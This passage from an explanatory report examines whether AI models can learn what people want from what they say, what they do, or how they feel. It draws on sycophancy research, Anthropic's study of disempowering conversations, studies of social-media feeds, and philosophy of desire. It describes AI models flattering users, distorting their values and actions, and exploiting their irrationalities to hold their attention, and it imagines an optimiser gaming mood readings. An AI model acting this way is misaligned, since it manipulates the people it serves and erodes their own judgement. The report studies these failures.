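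The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which until then had kept sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy worse and that the company had no test for excessive agreement. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic.

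OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, so its account is probably right in outline, though it doesn't show how much each change contributed. One of the biggest lessons OpenAI drew was that people had started asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*). The episode also shows a limit to flattery, since users complained loudly within days. A model that gushes over everything soon annoys people, but one that calmly agrees with the lawyer about her career would be less likely to prompt a complaint. Users don't simply want less warmth, either. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people complained about overly affirming assistants and complained again when an assistant turned cold.

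### What an affirming reply does to the person who reads it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic advice about personal conflicts affects people. They first found that 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

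The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum, all of which the community had also blamed on the poster. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse.

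After the live conversation, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being right and 1.0 to 1.5 for making amends. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after an affirming reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

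People nevertheless preferred the affirming model. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that the reply came from a human adviser. People trusted the supposed human more, but affirmation changed their judgement by about the same amount whether they thought the reply came from a human or an AI. Affirmation had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described the affirming model as fair or honest.

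The affirming replies probably had this effect partly because they mentioned the other person less often and included less about that person's point of view. If the lawyer asks whether she was wrong to miss her friend's birthday dinner, an answer that leaves out the friend's feelings makes her less likely to call and apologise.

Every participant in the experiments received either approval or disapproval, so part of the difference could come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves rather than affirming replies making them surer. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so the disapproving model may have misled some participants who were right. The results show that a few minutes of advice can shift people's confidence in the direction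 it points. They are weaker evidence that affirmation makes people more wrong, and they concern whether someone behaved well rather than what she wants from life.

### Wanting more and liking less

A single conversation also can't show what happens after the novelty wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model friendlier or colder by adding a pattern of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The friendliest of the five versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each participant a version, emotional or political topics, and a model with or without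 memory of earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, would separate from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in an addiction people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. At the first session, participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, partly because people had warmed to the colder versions. But sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of wanting, was six points higher on average with the friendlier versions and rose over the month. Users of the friendlier versions also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future.

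The friendlier versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to their emotional health or social connections after four weeks. People found a moderately friendly model the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the friendliest one put them off. This fits what happened with GPT-4o, whose users objected to the extreme version.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Across the whole trial, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two had moved independently, 28% of participants would have shown both changes. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person came to want the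 AI more while liking it less. With emotional conversations as well, it was one more for every 11 people.

The rise in sadness also came largely in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to a goodbye. Wanting something while enjoying it less doesn't by itself make the want mistaken, since people keep up many worthwhile habits after the first excitement has gone.

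The trial provides evidence that a model can help create the preferences it will later serve. If the developer asked users at the end of the month whether they wanted more of the AI's company, users of a friendly version would be more likely to sincerely say yes, and training on their answers would make the next model even friendlier. The trial also suggests that comparisons made in one sitting, the kind developers usually collect, exaggerate how much people will enjoy a friendly model later.

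Memory, by contrast, had little effect. People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but they didn't find it more engaging, and their emotional health was no different. This is compatible with the finding that a user profile makes models more agreeable, because Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt, not how often the model agreed with them. But it suggests that personalisation may affect people less than one might fear from how it changes the model's answers.

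### What happens in ordinary use

In trials like these, researchers decide how the model behaves and often what people talk about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might be *disempowering*, which they define as leaving someone with less accurate beliefs or value judgements that aren't really her own, or leading her to act in ways that don't fit her values.

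The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. There is potential for *reality distortion* when the model confirms a doubtful belief, and for *action distortion* when the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner. *Value judgement distortion* can occur when she lets the model decide what is right or what matters. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, gives an example that is nearly the same as the lawyer's story. Someone is thinking about leaving a job and, after talking to Claude, gives more weight to titles and pay than to the creative fulfilment she actually cares about.

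Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale. For value judgements, "none" means the assistant helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. "Mild" means the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, and "moderate" means she regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong. In a "severe" case, she might tell the assistant that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

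| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 2,100, there would be almost 48,000 of them in 100 million conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

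The ratings are only approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The category of value judgements also covers more than mistaken beliefs about one's own wants. In the 7,883 moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner toxic or manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. Such a judgement can still change what someone wants. For example, a woman who accepts that her boyfriend is a narcissist may conclude that she wants to leave him.

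Sharma and colleagues then looked for evidence that the potential harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically a user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs of distorted beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, but most of these users kept those beliefs and expressed no regret.

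The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in this sample. They warn that this isn't reassuring, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who adopts a new priority from her assistant may never notice where it came from, just as people in choice-blindness experiments sincerely defend choices they never made. The lawyer, who has no regrets at 41, wouldn't show up in such a search either.

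### Approval before and after

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but still above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief.

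The drop among people who had acted is partly circular, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and users with regrets are unlikely to press thumbs up. There is stronger evidence that people tend to approve of these conversations while they are having them. However, users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows what they would have thought of a different answer to the same question. People who ask Claude about relationship troubles may also be more grateful for any reply than people who ask for help with broken code.

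If users approve of disempowering answers, a reward model might learn to favour them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected answers by the reward model's scores. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The result fits the weak preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human comparisons better than the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. It also means that ordinary training did little to discourage disempowering answers.

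The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. The rise might have come from new models, from users growing more comfortable discussing personal matters, or from a change in who left ratings, and the data can't separate these explanations. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, but it thinks this won't be enough, because many users were actively asking the assistant to decide for them.

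### From minutes to years

The longest of these experiments lasted a month, but the lawyer uses her assistant for seven years, and small effects could add up over that time. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust an affirming model more and are more eager to use it again, which gives it more chances to affirm them. Sharma and colleagues argue that distorted choices also compound, because someone who acts on values that aren't hers ends up in circumstances that suit those values. When the lawyer is 41, for example, most of her colleagues put work first, and they seldom tell her that she is missing anything.

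But a one-point rise in confidence may have worn off by the next morning, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check for this in any of their experiments. People also hear from others, and the lawyer's sister may well tell her that she works too much, at least while they still see each other. And if a friendly assistant's appeal fades over a month, the assistant's influence might fade too. Kirk and colleagues' trial can't show whether it does, because they didn't measure whether participants became more or less sure of what they wanted from life.

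Several results suggest that the typical effect on well-being is close to zero. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but didn't become any happier. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had emotional conversations with a model for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to it only once. Participants who discussed politics ended up slightly better off than the single-conversation group, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to talk for a month or only once. Kirk and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which AI companions improved people's mood or made them less lonely.

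An assistant could also correct someone's mistaken belief about what she wants. If the lawyer asked about the job in Singapore, it might remind her that she had twice let a recruiter's deadline pass and ask her why. Sharma and colleagues reserved their best rating for conversations in which the assistant helped someone work out her own values, but a conversation in which values never came up could also get a good rating. They therefore can't say how often Claude gave such help, or whether it left anyone better off.

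As with forecasting errors, researchers have looked harder for failures than for successes. A fairer test would record what people say they want before they start using an assistant, then randomly assign some of them an assistant that affirms their plans and others one that asks questions or only carries out tasks. A year later, the researchers could compare how sure people in each group were of their original goals and how many were glad they had pursued them.

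## Would an AI do better to watch what people do or measure how they feel?

If an assistant can't rely on what the lawyer says she wants, it could instead infer it from what she does, using her calendar, messages and browsing history. Or an app could ask about her mood several times a day, and the assistant could give her more of whatever tends to come before she reports a good one. Social media companies have tried the first approach on billions of people, and researchers have compared the results with what those people say they want.

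### The bowl of chips

Large platforms mostly rank posts by *engagement*, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, on the assumption that people engage with what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, compares such a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will move it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

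Their model divides a user into a quick impulse, "system 1", and a forward-looking judgement, "system 2", whose preferences they treat as what the user really wants. Posts arrive one after another. Each is worth v on average to system 2 and costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from the session. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her, but she may not stop. After any post there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one before she considers leaving. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's *moreishness*. On average,

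session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session she wanted and the second covers the posts she saw only because she couldn't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, this gives:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in posts | Net benefit to the user |
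|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a platform can change only moreishness and maximises session length, it will settle at 20 posts, from which she gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the other numbers are, provided the posts were worth her time to begin with. A platform could also reach 20 posts by leaving p at zero and raising q to 0.95, and then her benefit would be 20. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which kind of change it has made.

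Moreish posts are often better posts too. If v = 2 + p, session length and benefit both rise until p reaches about 0.68, where the average session is 12 posts and the benefit is 14.7. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, so the two diverge as Ana's stated preference and considered judgement did. The longest sessions, of nearly 30 posts, again give the user no benefit.

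The platform in this model cares only about its users' welfare, and it fails because it can't observe that welfare directly. Real platforms also have a financial reason to prefer engagement. According to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds built around users' own goals, Meta found in 2020 that making feeds more chronological cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%.

The lawyer answers emails at eleven at night the way people keep eating chips. Each one takes only a minute, and then there is another. An assistant that learned her preferences from how she spends her evenings would wrongly conclude that she enjoys email more than anything else.

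### What Twitter's users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

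The tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each). Readers felt angrier after reading them (by 0.27), though also slightly happier (by 0.12).

Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices a little higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political choices lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement. So behaviour was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, but a tolerable one for the rest.

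Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the engagement ranking, and more happiness.

It also made the feed more one-sided, though, when people had asked for a more agreeable one. The partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the reader's opponents disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell too, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The problem may be fixable, since breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. But nobody used any of these simulated feeds, and the pool of tweets was tiny. The algorithm had already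 picked half of them for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from.

### Feeds built on stated values

Later experiments let people set the ranking themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues used a language model to label posts by 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. They gave 141 people a standard values questionnaire and re-ranked each person's X (formerly Twitter) feed by one of that person's top values. Participants who saw this feed beside the engagement feed picked out the value-based one 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved several.

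The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's own (rank correlation 0.06). So a platform can turn a person's stated values into a visibly different feed. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured whether people recognised the feed, not whether they liked it or felt better for using it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to design a feed for an invented person, the participants put trustworthiness and diversity first but kept some entertainment. They considered the result both better and more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed. The sample is small and deliberately excludes people whose clicks matched what they said they wanted. The participants were also choosing for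 somebody else, which makes it easier to pick wholesome reading.

The largest field experiments have ranked feeds by goals that researchers chose. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, promoting posts that were constructive, bridged political divides or reported reliable news. Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences. A team at Northwestern University (2026) reduced the reach of extreme users, which cut exposure to toxic posts without reducing people's enjoyment. These trials show that platforms can rank posts by goals other than engagement, but they provide little evidence about whether users know what is good for them.

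Some evidence also favours behaviour. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the earlier ones, and 71% from the instructions. It predicted as well from two past choices as from the full instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the choices, so words can apparently express these preferences, but people seem to have had trouble finding them.

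But Ellis and Huang scored the predictions against what people later chose, so correctly predicting that someone would repeat a mistake counted as understanding them. Past choices had their biggest advantage for people who often departed from the standard theory of rational choice, which may mean that the AI was learning their errors.

General statements about what people want also leave out a lot of detail. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed responses from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated real answers. Those who cared about a quality favoured models that other people saw as strong on it. But their ratings were linked at least as closely to features the survey didn't mention, such as length and formatting.

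On this evidence, an AI shouldn't simply replace what people say with what they do. What people say about political tweets is useful because it differs from what they click on. Their choices are more useful when they have stable tastes but describe them badly, as the lawyer might with restaurants.

### The same choices, opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an engineer can't work out which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes from behaviour alone, however much of it the engineer collects.

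They describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which is how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only the result, her *policy* π, where p(R) = π. The lawyer twice let a recruiter's deadline for a job abroad pass. At least three combinations of wants and planner fit that:

| Explanation | Value of staying | Value of going | How she chooses |
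|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
| She wants to go and chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Picks the lower value |
| She doesn't care either way | 0 | 0 | Lets every deadline pass |

An assistant that believed she wanted to stay would stop forwarding the offers, while one that believed she wanted to go would fill in the next application for her. Watching a third deadline pass wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict it. The proof shows that even if the observer knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation, any reward would still fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Without further assumptions, the assistant can't rule out a serious failure either. Whatever it does, some reward fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible assistant's could be.

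When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning "wants to stay, chooses well" into its mirror image takes two minus signs, one on the values and one on the rule for choosing, so the programs are almost the same length. The simplest explanations include useless ones, such as that she wants nothing, or that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. A realistic account would have to specify how far habit, tiredness or a colleague's remark sways her, so it would be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their formal results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

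To choose between these explanations, the assistant needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake. It can't get these from observation. The most modest is that people get what they want more often than not. This rules out the lawyer who always picks the option she likes less, but not the ordinary one who wanted to go and kept putting off the form. To recognize that the ordinary lawyer wanted to go, the assistant needs a more specific assumption, for example that people put too much weight on the next few hours. Other researchers have used assumptions like this to infer someone's preferences and biases together.

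We could also assume that some parts of a person have more authority than others. Kleinberg and colleagues do this when they count system 2's preferences and ignore system 1's. If the assistant believes the lawyer when she sighs that she should have applied, it is also making an assumption, because speech is behaviour, and the theorem applies to a record of everything she says, just as it does to a record of her actions.

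The result is less bleak than it sounds. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few of these would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. In practice, the difficult cases are those where sensible people disagree, such as whether the lawyer's late evenings are dedication, as her boss would say, or a bad habit, as her sister would.

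### When an algorithm learns people's weaknesses

An AI can infer what people want from their behaviour only if it knows what kinds of mistakes they make. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that this knowledge is dangerous in itself, because an AI with some other goal can use it against people.

They simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and Δ_p the distance on the irrational ones. The probability that she watches to the end is

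e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

so a video can hold her attention either by suiting her or by exploiting her. Her benefit is 10 − 100Δ_R², which depends only on how well it suits her. Zero means that she would have done equally well to spend the time on something else.

A system with complete information about the user, built only to keep her watching, did so 77% of the time and left her with an average benefit of about −2.4. A system with the same information that picked the video she would like best gave her about +3, but she finished only 46% of its videos, so a company comparing the two by viewing figures would drop the one that was good for its users.

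Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems with partial information about the user. The one given only her preferences did her the least harm at first, but it learned her weaknesses from what she watched, and her benefit declined. The one given only her weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could and improved as it learned her tastes. Over time, both behaved more like the system given full information. Withholding information about people's irrationalities from an AI therefore protects them only for a while if the AI's goal is to hold their attention.

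The figures depend on invented formulas in which tricks never give the user any pleasure, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate real harm. The same knowledge could also help the user, depending on the assistant's goal. An assistant that knew about the lawyer's late-night emails could hold them until morning, but one trained to maximise how much she uses it would have little reason to do so.

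There are hints of similar effects on real platforms. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, report that, in an earlier field experiment, algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity. A feed can also change the person it is learning from. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks. The users' engagement rose and their political opinions became more conservative, so their later clicks partly reflect the algorithm's effect on them.

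### Measuring how people feel

Measuring feelings can reveal harm that doesn't show up in clicks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. Posts hostile to the other party made people sadder and angrier straight away, but didn't significantly change their rates of reposting or favouriting. Many people also keep using platforms that make them feel slightly worse. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* describes a trial with more than 35,000 participants, in which those who left one of the platforms for six weeks felt better. Leaving Facebook produced about 15% of the gain from an average psychological treatment, and leaving Instagram about 22%.

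How people feel can also contradict what they say they want. Most people would probably say they want fewer insults in their feeds. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 people in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness by 0.34, compared with people whose feeds weren't filtered this way. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect.

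Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. This fits the finding that symptoms rose among heavy users of Facebook and X but hardly at all among those who mainly used Reddit, where fewer posts come from people they know. However, this is a single, fairly small study. A larger trial by Stray and colleagues included a ranking that demoted toxic posts and found no overall effect on well-being. Still, a developer who relied on clicks or users' requests would never have looked for the problem.

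Researchers measure well-being in two main ways. In *experience sampling*, a phone prompts people at various times to report how they feel at that moment, and the researcher averages the answers over days or weeks. This is the closest practical measure of what this report calls experienced well-being. The other way is to ask people for a judgment, such as how satisfied they are with their life as a whole on a scale from 0 to 10. People have to remember, compare and decide what matters to answer this kind of question.

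The two can differ because memory is selective. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people remembered a week as more unpleasant than they had reported at the time. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had students hold one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully. They chose based on their memory, so an AI that watched their choices would have made the same mistake.

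They can also disagree because a verdict covers more than mood. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, while their day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. A reanalysis that Kahneman co-wrote in 2023 found that mood levels off only among the least happy people, so the gap is smaller than it first appeared. But the lawyer's scores could easily differ. At 41 she might give her life an eight, thinking of the partnership and the flat, while the mood readings on her phone average four.

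Her assistant could learn something from those readings that her five stars conceal, but it would be a mistake to make them its goal. Suppose she has quarrelled with her sister, and a difficult phone call would lower her mood by three points at each of the next two readings, then raise it by 0.1 points at each of six daily readings for 90 days. An assistant that maximises the next reading will advise against the call, even though the drop totals 6 points and the later gain totals 54.

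Adding up the readings over a season corrects this in principle, but the assistant then has to detect a gain of 0.1. If single readings typically vary by 1.5 points, and the assistant compares 540 readings from before the call with 540 after it, chance produces a difference of about 0.09. Readings from the same day resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. An assistant that learns from such data will favour things with quick, obvious effects, like a funny video, over things with slow effects, like a repaired friendship. It might also favour the friendlier chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested, which improved people's mood after a conversation but not their emotional health over the month.

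A powerful optimiser could also raise the readings without improving her life. It could schedule treats just before the phone buzzes, or withhold bad news until after the evening's last reading. Even perfectly accurate readings would leave out things she cares about for reasons other than mood. An assistant that maximised them might talk her out of sitting with a dying parent or the job at the public defender's office.

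Behaviour, testimony and feelings go wrong in different ways, which is the main reason to consult more than one of them.

| Source | What it captures | Typical error | What strong optimisation leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Priorities a person can put into words, including ones her habits work against | She mispredicts her feelings, or leaves out something she takes for granted | Ana's 39.5-hour working week |
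| Revealed preference | Tastes she can't describe, and the trade-offs she makes in practice | The observer mistakes impulse, habit or delay for a want | A feed she can't put down and gains nothing from |
| Experienced well-being | How her days feel, including harm she hasn't noticed or explained | Slow effects disappear in the noise, and purpose doesn't register | Pleasant moments timed for the readings, and no difficult phone calls |

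## By what standard can a statement about one's own wants be mistaken?

A statement can be mistaken only if there is a fact for it to get wrong. The lawyer's moods and choices may not fit her claim that career success matters more to her than anything else, but they aren't the same thing as what she wants. Considered judgement, the working standard so far, is one candidate for the fact that would make her claim true or false. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have defended other standards, and they disagree about who counts as mistaken.

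Two cases illustrate the disagreement. One man is addicted to heroin and craves it more than anything else, but says he wants to be rid of the craving. Another is attracted to men, lives in a town that condemns this, and says he wants to be rid of the attraction. Both feel a strong desire that their society disapproves of, and both hate themselves for it. Most people would still say that the addict is right about what he wants and the other man is wrong, but it is hard to explain why. A reader of John Wentworth's 2025 essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* compared two similar men as a test for any theory of values.

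### Learning what one already values

Wentworth and David Lorell think people hold beliefs about their own values and correct those beliefs as evidence comes in. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they start from ordinary remarks, such as someone saying she thought she wanted something until she tried it. She is describing a false belief about a want, not just an urge that has passed. By "values" they mean something inside the mind that stated preferences, revealed preferences and momentary pleasure all reflect imperfectly.

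On this account, people learn what they value from reward, the brain's signal that something feels good or bad. For example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming and thinks less of them. She hears that they are healthy and thinks better of them again, without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths and that she would have felt disgusted whatever she valued, so she partly discounts the disgust.

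Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that she has the automatic aversion and, independently, a 20% chance that eating larvae goes against her values. Either would be enough to disgust her. Feeling disgust raises the chance of a conflict with her values from 20% to 33%. Once she is certain of the aversion, that chance drops back to 20%.

The addict can reason in the same way. Heroin acts directly on the brain's reward system, so he would crave it whatever he valued, and the craving is very weak evidence of his values. The other man can discount his shame because anyone raised in that town might feel it. But he could instead discount his attraction as mere biology, and his neighbours would probably encourage him to. To reach the right answer, he must already have some idea of which feelings come from his values and which are only built-in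 reactions. One reader asked how people are supposed to know that their built-in reactions aren't values. The reply explained the statistics but didn't settle what the "real values" are.

The philosopher Krista Lawlor also thinks people discover what they want, though she writes about desires rather than values. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine then begins to notice that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to herself to see whether it sticks. If she notices that her daydreams are all about a child exactly like her son, she may conclude that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

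In Lawlor's account, Katherine is looking for the desire that best explains what keeps going through her mind. Two signs suggest that she has found it. The desire makes sense of her daydreams, and the daydreams change once she has named it. She stops asking whether she wants a child and starts asking how to manage having one. Neither sign is conclusive, because not knowing makes some people so anxious that they cling to the first answer they think of.

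Some philosophers don't accept that there is anything to discover. Lawlor discusses Charles Taylor, who holds that interpreting our feelings helps to shape them, and Richard Moran, who holds that a rational person normally answers "Do I want another child?" by deciding whether another child is worth wanting. On Moran's view, Katherine can fail to make up her mind, but she ordinarily can't get the answer wrong. Lawlor replies that this doesn't fit the experience of searching for an answer. Katherine feels that she already does or doesn't want another child, and that finding out which matters a great deal.

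Lawlor's method can distinguish between the two men. The addict may find that he daydreams about mornings without heroin, which would support what he says. The other man may find that he daydreams about living openly with a partner, and that what he wants to be rid of is his neighbours' contempt. The verdicts depend on what each man daydreams about. The method also counts the addict's craving as a real desire, so he is right both that he wants heroin and that he wants to stop wanting it.

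### Do taught ideals count?

People learn many of their ambitions from others, so it is unclear whether a taught ideal can be one of their own values. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* distinguishes a person's values from Goodness. Her values are roughly whatever fills her with yearning when she imagines it, a feeling he calls "yumminess". Goodness is what parents, teachers, religions and films tell people they should value. He thinks people should keep the parts of Goodness that serve their values in the long run and drop the rest. One of his examples is a gay man in a disapproving society, whose teaching seldom removes his attraction to men but often makes him ashamed of it.

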